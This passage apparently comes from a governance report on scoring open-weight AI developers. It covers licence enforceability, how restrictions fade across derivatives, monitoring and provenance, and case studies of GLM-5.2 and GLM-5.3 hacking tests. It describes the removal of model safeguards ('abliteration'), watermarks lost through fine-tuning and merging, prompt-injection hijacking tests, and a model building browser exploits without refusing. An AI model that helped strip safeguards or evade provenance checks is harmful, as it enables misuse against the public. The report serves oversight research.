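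Restrictions on use seem to be getting rarer among the leading models. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a mid-2026 article, lists Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, gpt-oss and Mistral's latest models under Apache 2.0, and GLM-5 under MIT. Of the six developers it covers, only Meta still had its own licence, for Llama. Llama 4 dates from 2025, so the article gives no example of a 2026 model whose licence bans harmful uses.

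That list predates Muse Spark Open and leaves out Moonshot and Amazon, so a rater should read the licence files for Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 and Ergo before concluding that restrictions have disappeared. A rater should also look for policies published outside the licence. If Google still expects people to follow a separate use policy for Gemma 4, it has the same conflict as Alibaba.

DeepSeek has moved in the same direction. Chae and colleagues found that it used its own licence, with use restrictions, for models it had trained directly. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company now releases weights mainly under the MIT licence. It also describes a DeepSeek policy, published on December 3, under which approval to offer a model online doesn't count as approval to publish its weights. If DeepSeek follows this policy, it will do more for safety than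 the old restrictions did, because the company can still decide not to release a dangerous model's weights.

### Whether a court would enforce a ban

Suppose someone downloads an image model whose licence bans fake sexual images of real people, then opens a website that sells such images. The developer wants to use the licence to stop this.

Copyright would be the developer's best tool, because it applies to everyone who copies a work, whether or not they agreed to a licence. But US copyright protects what human authors create, and an automated training process sets a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concludes that copyright largely does not cover weights. Chae and colleagues also think protection is unlikely, although no court has settled the question. Without copyright, the website's owner may not need the developer's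 permission, so the licence's conditions may have no force.

The developer could instead argue that the download formed a contract. This argument is strongest if the user had to click to accept the terms before downloading. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure people notice them. Even with a click, some courts won't let a contract forbid copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses would probably be easier to enforce than the bans on building competing models that many AI companies also include in their terms.

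A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If someone got the model from a friend or an unofficial download page, the developer has no agreement with them. The OpenRAIL-M licence is meant to solve this by requiring anyone who shares the model to bind the recipient to the same terms, but if one person leaves the terms out, later recipients may not be bound by them.

The developer also has to discover the misuse and identify who is responsible. This is fairly easy when the misuse happens on a public website, but the developer may never learn of someone who makes the images at home and shares them privately. A user in another country may also be beyond the reach of courts in the developer's country.

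Even a win in court would have limited effect. A judge might order the owner to stop or to pay damages, although the developer could struggle to show that the images had cost it money. The Llama licence requires users to delete the model after their licence is terminated, but Meta can't check private computers, and users could get another copy elsewhere. A court order would be most effective against a popular service, because many of its customers couldn't run the model themselves.

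No developer seems to have tested these arguments in court. Henderson and Lemley found that, as of 2024, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its use restrictions. The only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts on hosted platforms. No developer appears to have sued since. Stable Diffusion would have been an obvious test, because people have used it to make sexual images that its licence almost certainly forbids. Cost is a poor explanation for the lack of lawsuits, since some of the companies that impose these terms are among the largest in the world.

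The closest thing to enforcement came in August 2024, when San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The city sued under California's unfair competition law, so it did not have to show that the owners had agreed to a licence.

### Laws and official guidance

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators, rather than companies, to decide which uses to ban. Legislation can also make licence terms enforceable when they otherwise wouldn't be. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires certain developers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The licensee must then stop using the system. The Act imposes that duty directly, so the duty applies whether or not anyone owns the weights, though it is still hard to enforce against someone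 the authorities can't find.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, lists removable safeguards among the weaknesses of open models. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which reproduces a broadcast interview, adds that the framework specifies what people who download and use open models must not do.

The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in the interview that regulators could use it to judge companies. This is plausible because China's internet regulator oversaw the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A Chinese company might therefore follow the official list even if it doubted that a developer could enforce a similar one. This would have little influence on users outside China.

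### How quickly restrictions disappear among derivatives

Many restrictions are lost long before anyone could take a case to court. A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's abilities, but the original licence appears on the new download page only if someone adds it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often people include the licence.

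The researchers collected data on 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, model cards and page names to work out which models were derived from which, then used software to look for use restrictions in each licence. On a sample of 200 licences, 96% of those the software flagged had restrictions, and it caught 91% of those with restrictions. The researchers started with 1,916 original models that had restrictions and traced 133,812 derivatives up to ten steps away. A fine-tuned version of an original is one step away, and a compressed copy of that version is two.

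The share of derivatives that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 35% would show one after two steps and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also found that public information was enough to determine the status of only 38% of derivatives one step from the original. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 9% by the seventh. The researchers call the seventh step the "governance horizon", because by then more than 80% of derivatives are impossible to judge from public evidence. Most derivatives are only a few steps from an original, but the evidence is already poor after one step.

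Merging models creates another problem because their licences may conflict. When only some of the parent models had restrictions, 6.6% of the merged models were released under a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. The difference is small, and the models' ages might explain part of it.

Other kinds of open software don't lose their terms in the same way. The researchers looked at Python packages that depend on software under the GPL, a licence that requires people to keep its terms when they share modified versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average licence strictness fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps, then roughly levelled off. Python packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, so the connection is easier to trace.

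The study measures whether restrictions are visible, not whether they are legally binding. A restriction may still apply after people stop mentioning it, and a visible one may be unenforceable. The study covers only one site and excludes repositories with restricted access, which may include some that require people to accept terms before downloading.

Hosting sites could slow the loss of information. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that models with missing terms inherit those of their ancestors. The rule had no effect on the horizon when applied to fewer than half of these models, partly because many had no ancestor with known terms. Requiring every model to have a declared licence worked better. Enforcing this for 75% of the models with missing terms moved the horizon from 7 steps to about 20 on average. The simulation labelled a model as restricted if it had no known terms to inherit,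 so some of the new labels could be wrong.

### Whether restrictions deserve credit

The main objection to giving credit for use restrictions is that they burden people who obey them and barely affect anyone else. Someone planning a biological attack is already prepared to break far more serious laws, while a careful medical company might pay lawyers to interpret a vague ban or choose a worse model to avoid it. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms also discourage good-faith research. Without a research exception, a ban on removing safeguards would forbid the adversarial fine-tuning that outside testers need to do.

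This is a convincing argument against giving credit for preventing severe misuse, but businesses and public bodies may follow terms that a court might not enforce, because they are easy to identify and have reputations to protect. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified systems without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI. This is an advantage only if the government would have taken such a policy seriously.

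Chae and colleagues argue that use policies can also create shared expectations, even when nobody goes to court. They suggest that hosting sites remove or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse. If the original licence clearly banned a use, a site would have a simple reason to take down a derivative advertised for that use. But a site can write the same ban into its own rules, so it doesn't need the developer's licence to act.

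There is no good evidence yet that use policies reduce misuse, and Chae and colleagues leave that question to future research. A rater could reasonably give a clear policy a little credit for discouraging ordinary misuse, but none for preventing severe misuse. A developer that chooses MIT or Apache 2.0 would then lose very little credit, which seems right if it tested the model carefully before release.

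### What to score beyond the text

A long list of banned uses is easy to write. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the software project Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. A developer can't control what strangers do with downloaded weights, but it can choose how to present its terms and how to respond when someone breaks them. A rater can check for:

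- **Consistency.** The licence includes the use policy or refers to it, and grants no rights that contradict it.
- **Agreement before download.** People have to accept the terms on the official page, and the model card summarises them.
- **Terms on derivatives.** The licence requires people to pass the restrictions on, and the developer does this for its own smaller or compressed versions.
- **Room for research.** The terms allow outsiders to test and publish what happens when they remove the safeguards.
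- **Action on reports.** The developer provides a way to report breaches and publishes what it did about them.

Action on reports deserves the most credit. Suppose developer A bans 50 uses and never mentions them again. Developer B bans only ten, but reports that in one year it received 40 complaints, wrote to 12 companies and asked hosting sites to remove nine derivatives. B should score higher. Merely saying that it enforces its policy would put B's claim at level 1 on the evidence scale. Publishing the figures and explaining how it handled complaints raises the claim to level 2, and confirmation from the hosting sites would raise it to level 3.

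A developer should lose credit if it cites its licence in answer to a safety question that calls for testing. NTIA asked whether open models could make systems in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice less fair. Henderson and Lemley quote Meta's 2024 response, in which the company mentioned its guides to responsible use and pointed out that Llama 2's policy prohibited certain high-risk uses. The policy set out Meta's expectations of users, but it was not evidence of how the model would behave if they ignored it.

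## Monitoring derivative models after release

A developer that promises to monitor its model after release could mean any of three things:

- **Derivatives posted in public.** Anyone can search Hugging Face for modified versions of a model, including the developer.
- **Private use of downloaded copies.** The developer sees nothing, because these copies never contact it.
- **Harm that surfaces in the world.** The developer depends on victims, police, journalists and researchers, who may not know which model caused the harm.

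Some of the worst misuse can happen in private. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who make child sexual abuse images prefer open models because they run offline on the user's own device. Outsiders often discover such harm before the developer does. For example, the nonprofit AI Forensics uncovered the incident recorded in OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). A rater should therefore give no credit for "monitoring" until the developer specifies what it monitors.

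### How many derivatives have lost their safeguards

A commonly cited figure of about 7,000 models comes from the same talk, not from a study. Casper told the audience to search Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated". An abliterated model is one whose weights someone has edited to stop it refusing requests. Such a search misses models without those labels and counts repackaged copies as separate models.

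The newest detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by researchers at 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had posted. This gave 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. A language model then sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360 pages:

| What the page offers | Number |
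|---|---|
| An original model with its safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| A compressed copy of such a model | 8,164 |
| A merged model | 547 |
| A dataset for removing safeguards | 178 |

The first row is the best estimate of how many separate models people have stripped of safeguards. The larger total better indicates how easy such models are to find. Both figures are uncertain because nobody checked the sorting by hand, and the study left out private pages and other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

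The number of uncensored models is growing quickly. Producers posted about 89 original models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month after that. WYSU (2026), an American radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used machine learning to search more than 700,000 models on the site and found 11,598 uncensored ones. By its count, monthly additions rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. These sources used different methods, so the difference between their totals does not measure growth, but each shows an increase.

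These counts are poor measures of harm or of a developer's carelessness. People tend to modify models that are popular and small enough to run at home, and 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs study had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Özcan and colleagues note that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. OpenAI had already tested a version that didn't refuse, so these versions did not undermine its case for releasing the model. Deducting points for each derivative would mostly penalise developers for releasing popular models.

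### Tracing a model to its parent

People who post uncensored models usually advertise them as uncensored and often name the original model. Provenance methods, which identify a model's origin, are more useful when someone hides that origin, for example when a website sells access to a model under a new name.

One way to identify derivatives of a released model is to compare weights. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's structure intact, so a derivative resembles its parent more than an unrelated model does. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) used this to distinguish fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants from independently trained models. The method requires the suspect model's weights, and it doesn't detect models that learned by imitating the parent's outputs, which may have picked up the same dangerous abilities. Extensive fine-tuning can also weaken the resemblance. In *From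 Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two weight-based measures dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models, while the paper's proposed measure barely changed.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The developer can then test a suspect chatbot by asking it the question, without access to its weights. Some fingerprints last much longer than others. *DNF* (2026) reports that after two further rounds of fine-tuning, one scheme never worked and another worked every time. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) presents a fingerprint that survived model merging when several older ones did not.

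Other methods need no planted signal. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models remembering examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. The order of the examples is random, so if a suspect model also remembers the later ones better, it probably descends from the developer's model. *Stemma* (2026) compares models' responses to specially chosen prompts, but assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, which someone hiding its origin may do.

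In a common design for watermarking a model's text, a secret key labels some tokens "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours them. If a quarter of tokens are green, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 50, with a standard deviation of about 6 (√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75)). A text with 80 green tokens is almost five standard deviations above 50, which is very unlikely by chance.

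Developers of closed models add the watermark in the software that chooses each token. Someone with a downloaded copy can switch that software off, so the developer of an open model has to build the watermark into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such watermarks survive ordinary changes to a small Llama 2 model. The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected when false alarms were allowed on 5% of unwatermarked texts. KTH is another watermark that the model learns in training, and GaussMark adds secret random numbers to some of the weights.

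| Change to the model | Green-token watermark | KTH | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 77–78% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 68% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on maths | 75% | 18% | 69% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text | 35% | 9% | 48% |

Compression did little damage, but merging and fine-tuning often ruined the watermark, even though nobody was trying to remove it. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) made some progress in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* by simulating a merge at every step of training. For one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. But fine-tuning a model on a subject still cut detection in that subject from about 98% to 15–25%.

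Errors also add up when a developer searches a whole platform. Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). A provenance test that wrongly matched 1% of them would produce about 20,000 false matches. A match should therefore prompt an investigation. *Training Leaves Traces* warns that its scores do not prove where a model came from and recommends combining them with release records and human review.

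### Who can act on a derivative

Others are often better placed to act than the developer. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, divided up responsibilities after a 2024 workshop with GitHub. The table is based on its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, but separates inference providers, which run models for customers, from platforms that offer downloads.

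| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public derivatives and reports from users | Ask for removal, warn others, change the next release |
| Adapter, who modifies the model | Their own data and changes | Test the derivative and preserve its safeguards |
| Hosting platform | Uploads and complaints | Remove or hide models, suspend uploaders |
| Inference provider | Requests and answers | Screen requests, ban customers |
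| Application developer | How people use its product | Add filters and a way to report problems |

Someone who runs a model can learn a lot about how people use it. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics studied Hugging Face's Spaces, small applications that people run on the site, and created some of its own. It found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The developer of the underlying model would not have seen these requests.

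Official guidance on monitoring is also mainly for organisations that run AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes six kinds of monitoring, such as checking that a system still works and that it is secure against misuse. It excludes the spread of models and lists the question of who should monitor as unsettled. A rater therefore can't use it as a standard for developers of open weights.

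Hugging Face can do more than a developer about a model on its site. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* says that the company can remove content and suspend accounts. Uploaders must also take steps to prevent people from using their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says that Hugging Face added this duty after the regulator raised concerns, and that the company must enforce it when it learns of a breach. A developer's report can therefore oblige Hugging Face to act, but only on those two kinds of material and not, for example, on a model fine-tuned for hacking.

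Enforcement has been patchy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5% of the uncensored models it identified carried a warning label from Hugging Face. A letter to the company from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites a review of nearly 500 Spaces, in which 3% showed signs of screening outputs and none screened inputs. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says that judging the risks of a model takes more analysis than judging static content. That is true of model files, whose effects depend on how people use them, but it is a weaker excuse for Spaces, which are applications running on the company's own site.

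### When a modifier takes on legal duties

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a model can become a provider, the Act's term for whoever is legally responsible for it. The European Commission says this happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only its changes and any new training data. According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If modifiers can't estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

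Hardly anyone who removes safeguards will reach these thresholds. Z.ai used roughly 6.8 × 10^24 operations for the first phase of training GLM-5, and a third of that is about 2.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the model on 300 million tokens, the amount researchers used to attack the *Deep Ignorance* models, would take about:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6) ≈ 7.2 × 10^19

That is about one 30,000th of the threshold. The Commission set the threshold high to spare people who customise models from paperwork, which makes sense for a law firm adapting a model to its contracts. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is.

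The original developer of a model with systemic risk still has to report serious incidents. For less capable open models, looking for incidents is largely voluntary, so a rater has more reason to credit developers who do it.

### A dangerous derivative that nobody can recall

Suppose a developer finds that someone has fine-tuned its model on virology and posted the result. The developer's tests show the derivative is much better than the original at a dangerous task. The developer can ask the platform to remove the derivative, perhaps for breaching the licence, but can't delete it.

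Removing a model might achieve little. In the 10a Labs study, people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, often under other accounts. Platforms may also remove only some of the models reported to them. After Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified models that broke Hugging Face's rules, the company removed some but not all of them. Even a complete ban can move models to another site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users of the site Civitai organised to save models it had said it would ban, then uploaded them to Hugging Face.

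It would be worth asking platforms to act on uncensored models. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs study, so a platform could reduce the supply by acting on a few accounts. Of the software projects that used uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama, which makes models easy to run, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. This suggests that making a model harder to find and run would put off some casual users, though probably not someone planning a biological attack.

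The developer should look for copies of the derivative first and then contact every host at once, without publicising the derivative's name. It should also tell a body such as AISI or CAISI, which can test the derivative and warn defenders. A rater should give credit for a quick and thorough response even if a platform refuses to help. But the response should not improve the developer's score for how dangerous its model is, because people may already have private copies.

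### What a developer can fairly be scored on

A developer can't fairly be blamed for failing to see private use, but it can do the following:

| Practice | Deserves credit | Falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | A public address for safety reports, with response times | A general contact form |
| Searches for derivatives | Dates, sites, method and error rate on a hand-checked sample | "We monitor the ecosystem" |
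| Removal requests | Numbers, reasons and the platforms' responses | No record |
| Incident findings | What happened and how far the model contributed | Only incidents that ended well |
| Next release | A specific change to the tests, threshold or decision | Findings that the developer never mentions again |

Claims about some of these practices can reach level 3 on the evidence scale, because outsiders can repeat a search of public pages, and platforms can confirm removal requests. The maker of a small, weak model might need only a reporting channel and an occasional search. Casper and colleagues found that none of the ten leading developers they examined reported any way of tracing derivatives, so even a modest published search would be an improvement.

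Searches should concentrate on derivatives that add dangerous abilities. A developer that tested a helpful-only variant before release should not be surprised by a version that merely stops refusing. A derivative that outperforms the developer's own adversarially fine-tuned model is much more informative, because it shows the developer underestimated what others could do.

Suppose a developer's fine-tuned model scored 35% on a test of dangerous ability, but a public derivative later scored 48%. The developer's next model scores 40% after the same fine-tuning, and the developer's threshold for withholding weights is 50%. If outsiders could again add 13 points, the new model would reach 53%, so the developer should improve its fine-tuning and test again before deciding whether to publish the weights.

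## Rating what a developer did or what its model can be made to do

A process criterion scores what a developer does before or after release, which includes most of the practices above, from testing to monitoring. An outcome criterion scores what the released model, or a modified version of it, can do or has been used to do. For example, a process criterion could score whether a developer tried removing its model's refusals before release. Outcomes include the modified model's score on a hacking test and any real attack in which someone uses it.

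Health researchers have argued for decades about the same choice in rating hospitals. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* (Lovaglio, 2012) uses the health researcher Avedis Donabedian's distinction between the process of care and its outcomes. Giving a patient antibiotics before an operation is process, and whether the wound becomes infected is an outcome. Hospitals treat thousands of patients a year, which gives their raters statistics that AI raters lack, but many of the arguments apply to both.

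### Why score process

A developer controls its own process, including how it tests a model and whether it publishes the weights, but it can't choose who downloads them. A rater can also score process before anyone gets hurt. Lovaglio adds that a poor process score shows the developer what to fix. A developer that scores 0 on testing a modified model knows what to do next time, whereas one that learns its model was used in a crime may not know which step went wrong.

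Rating developers on their process also seems fairer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes cases in which it seems right to judge people partly for things beyond their control, even though most of us also believe that people are responsible only for what they control. Suppose two developers run the same tests, get the same results and publish equally capable models, and a criminal gang happens to use one of the models in an attack. A rating based on harm would fail that model's developer and pass the other, even though both would have deserved the same rating the day before.

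An unexpected ability counts as bad luck only until the developer has had a chance to test for it. Z.ai wrote that the cyber ability of GLM-5.3 had developed faster than it expected, but Axios reported at the launch that the company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise. Z.ai could also measure the result before publishing the weights.

Another problem with judging developers by harm is that serious harm is rare. Suppose a careless release has a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year, and a careful one has a 1% chance. After a year, 95% of the careless releases and 99% of the careful ones will have a clean record, so a clean record is little evidence that a release was careful. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* argues that outcome measures are worth developing only where the outcome is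 common enough to reveal real differences in quality. Even hospital deaths may be too rare or too noisy. *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice* cites modelling in which more than half of the hospitals with the worst care would probably have normal death rates.

### Why score outcomes

The public bears the outcomes. A patient cares much more about recovering than about whether the hospital followed its protocol. Outcomes also reflect everything that affects safety, including things no rater thought to list.

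Process scores often depend on what a company writes about itself. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave a company a point on each of 30 indicators if the researchers found public documents showing that it had kept its promise. Such a score partly measures disclosure, so a company can raise it by publishing more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that outside auditors could check what companies actually do.

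Hospital data provide good evidence that public process scores can be a poor guide to outcomes. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) covers about 78 Dutch hospitals a year from 2011 to 2018. It makes 204 comparisons between an outcome and a measure of process or resources, across breast cancer, colorectal cancer and hip replacements. Only 27 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about ten. Hospitals with better scores had better outcomes in 16 of the 27 and worse outcomes in the other 11.

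One possible explanation is gaming, since managers whose jobs depend on a score have a reason to inflate it. But experiments on individual patients have found that many good procedures work, so the study doesn't show that such procedures are useless. Salampessy and colleagues suggest that a hospital with many infections may respond by following the antibiotic guidelines more carefully, so good process and bad outcomes appear together. The same could happen with AI, because the developer of the most capable model has the most reason to test thoroughly. The most careful companies might therefore also release the most dangerous models.

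A rater should rely more on process criteria that have stronger evidence. *Assessing the quality of care* warns that process measures are valuable only when research shows that the process works. By that standard, filtering dangerous biology from training data deserves more confidence than a licence term that bans misuse. Researchers have compared filtered and unfiltered models, but nobody has shown that licence terms reduce misuse.

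### Attributing harm to one model

A rater who wants to use real incidents has to show that the model made a difference. Lovaglio describes blaming a hospital's quality of care for bad results as a "diagnosis through exclusion", made only after ruling out that the hospital treats sicker patients, records its data differently or was unlucky.

For AI models, the equivalent of sicker patients is a larger or more hostile group of users. If journalists link 20 crimes to a model with 10 million users, the rate is 2 per million users. A model with 1 million users and 5 linked crimes has a higher rate, 5 per million, despite fewer reported crimes. With open weights, nobody knows how many people run the model, so a rater can't calculate the rate.

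Early reports about GLM-5.2 show how little evidence a rater may have. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get the model to help with hacking. This is evidence of criminal interest, but it doesn't show that the model made a crime possible. If one of these people ran a private copy, no provider would have a record of the requests. Investigators would also need to know whether the attacker could have done as well with another model.

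Real incidents are therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a number in a rating. Tests of what the model can do avoid most of these problems, because testers can give every model the same tasks and repeat them.

### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on July 8, shows how much outsiders can learn from published weights. The agency downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though well behind the best closed ones. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the exploit-building milestones. Three closed American models reached between 38% and 57% with their outer layers of safeguards switched off.

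CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email. No publicly available attack succeeded. Against attacks designed specifically for it, the model held out longer than other open models, though not as long as the closed American models. This resistance helps protect businesses that use the model, but it doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who runs it, so a rater should not count it as a defence against severe misuse.

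The results for safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a published trick for getting past refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. That test measured how willingly and in how much detail the models answered, but not whether the answers were correct. SaferAI had reported no refusals in its own hacking and biology tests, so a refusal rate depends on how testers word their requests.

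CAISI did not test a version of the model with refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A rater can treat those results as level 3 evidence about the released model, but still needs results for a modified version.

The assessment also shows why outcomes are harder to fake. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and found that GLM-5.2 was also significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. One private test doesn't refute a claim about standard public tests, but Z.ai couldn't have prepared its model for it. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so without outside testing the public would have known very little about GLM-5.2's performance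 in those areas.

An American agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor. But AISI reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, so bias probably doesn't explain that part of the assessment.

### A cautious release with a worrying result

Z.ai released the next model, GLM-5.3, more cautiously, with a two-week delay and early access for security partners. Two months later, Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that the model had compromised all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, which can alert attackers to the flaw, and GLM-5.3 used this information. The model never refused, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

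The research on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total, including the work of building a realistic test environment, so $1,000 understates what a newcomer would spend. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost about as much and failed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it in the next release.

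Other outside tests found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

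None of this proves that Z.ai's process was careless. Part of the danger comes from the delay in delivering browser updates, which Mozilla can shorten but Z.ai can't. Fasano and colleagues, who criticised the release, accept that the same abilities can help defenders. But the delay doesn't make the Firefox result less serious. A rater should give Z.ai whatever credit its process earned, record the bad result separately, and ask whether the company ran a comparable test during the two weeks. If it did, it published the weights knowing the danger; otherwise, its testing missed an important use of the model.

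### Mistral's objection to its F

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral, which got an F overall in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, said the Index penalises open-source efforts like its own. It argued that businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models and can build the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

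Mistral is right that deployers control a great deal. A hospital knows its patients better than Mistral does and can choose a suitable classifier. If the hospital switches off every filter and its chatbot then gives dangerous advice, the hospital deserves most of the blame.

But the argument holds only if whoever runs the model wants controls, and someone planning a cyberattack doesn't. Only Mistral's decisions before release can affect that person's copy. Businesses also depend on Mistral's work, because they need to know what the model can do before choosing sensible controls.

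Openness also doesn't explain Mistral's F. Mistral had no published safety framework and, according to Axios, did not answer the institute's survey. It could have published a framework and answered the survey without closing its models. Z.ai, whose best model was also open, scored higher than xAI, whose best model was closed. The Index's fine-tuning indicator probably counts too little toward the total to explain the grade.

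Mistral's concern about concentrated power is a good reason to want open models. Mistral describes them in its statement as "independently scrutinized", and a rater can check this for a particular Mistral model by looking for published outside tests. Axios notes that the institute's panel includes prominent researchers who are very worried about advanced AI, so it is reasonable to read the underlying evidence rather than rely on the letter grade.

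### A worked example

Suppose a rater scores three developers on seven process criteria, from 0 for no evidence of the practice to 3 for thorough work that outsiders have confirmed. All the scores are invented.

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a modified model | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Marginal-risk assessment | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Withholding threshold | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Staged release | 3 | 0 | 0 |
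| Filtering and tamper resistance | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety tools and licence | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 21 | 17 | 1 | 6 |
| Percentage | 81% | 5% | 29% |

These percentages count every criterion equally, which is itself a choice. A rater concerned only with severe misuse might drop tools and licences, because a determined attacker can ignore both. The same rater might triple the weighting of filtering and tamper resistance, because they affect private copies. The maximum is then 24 points:

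- A: (3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 × 1 + 2) ÷ 24 = 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 67%
- B: 0 ÷ 24 = 0%
- C: (2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 3 × 3 + 0) ÷ 24 = 12 ÷ 24 = 50%

The order stays the same, but A's lead over C shrinks from 52 points to 17, even though none of the developers has done anything differently. If filtering and tamper resistance counted five times as much as each of the others, A and C would tie at 60%.

A rater should therefore choose the weightings before seeing the scores, publish them and show how the results change under reasonable alternatives. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries, at least publishes its weightings. Within each area, government policy counts for 60% of the score, supporting conditions for 30% and the work of civil society groups for 10%. The best reason to weight a practice heavily is evidence that it prevents the harm in question.

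Suppose B's model is weak and A's is the most capable open model yet released. After adversarial fine-tuning, A's model scores 60% on a test of dangerous ability and B's scores 10%. The best previous open model scored 45%.

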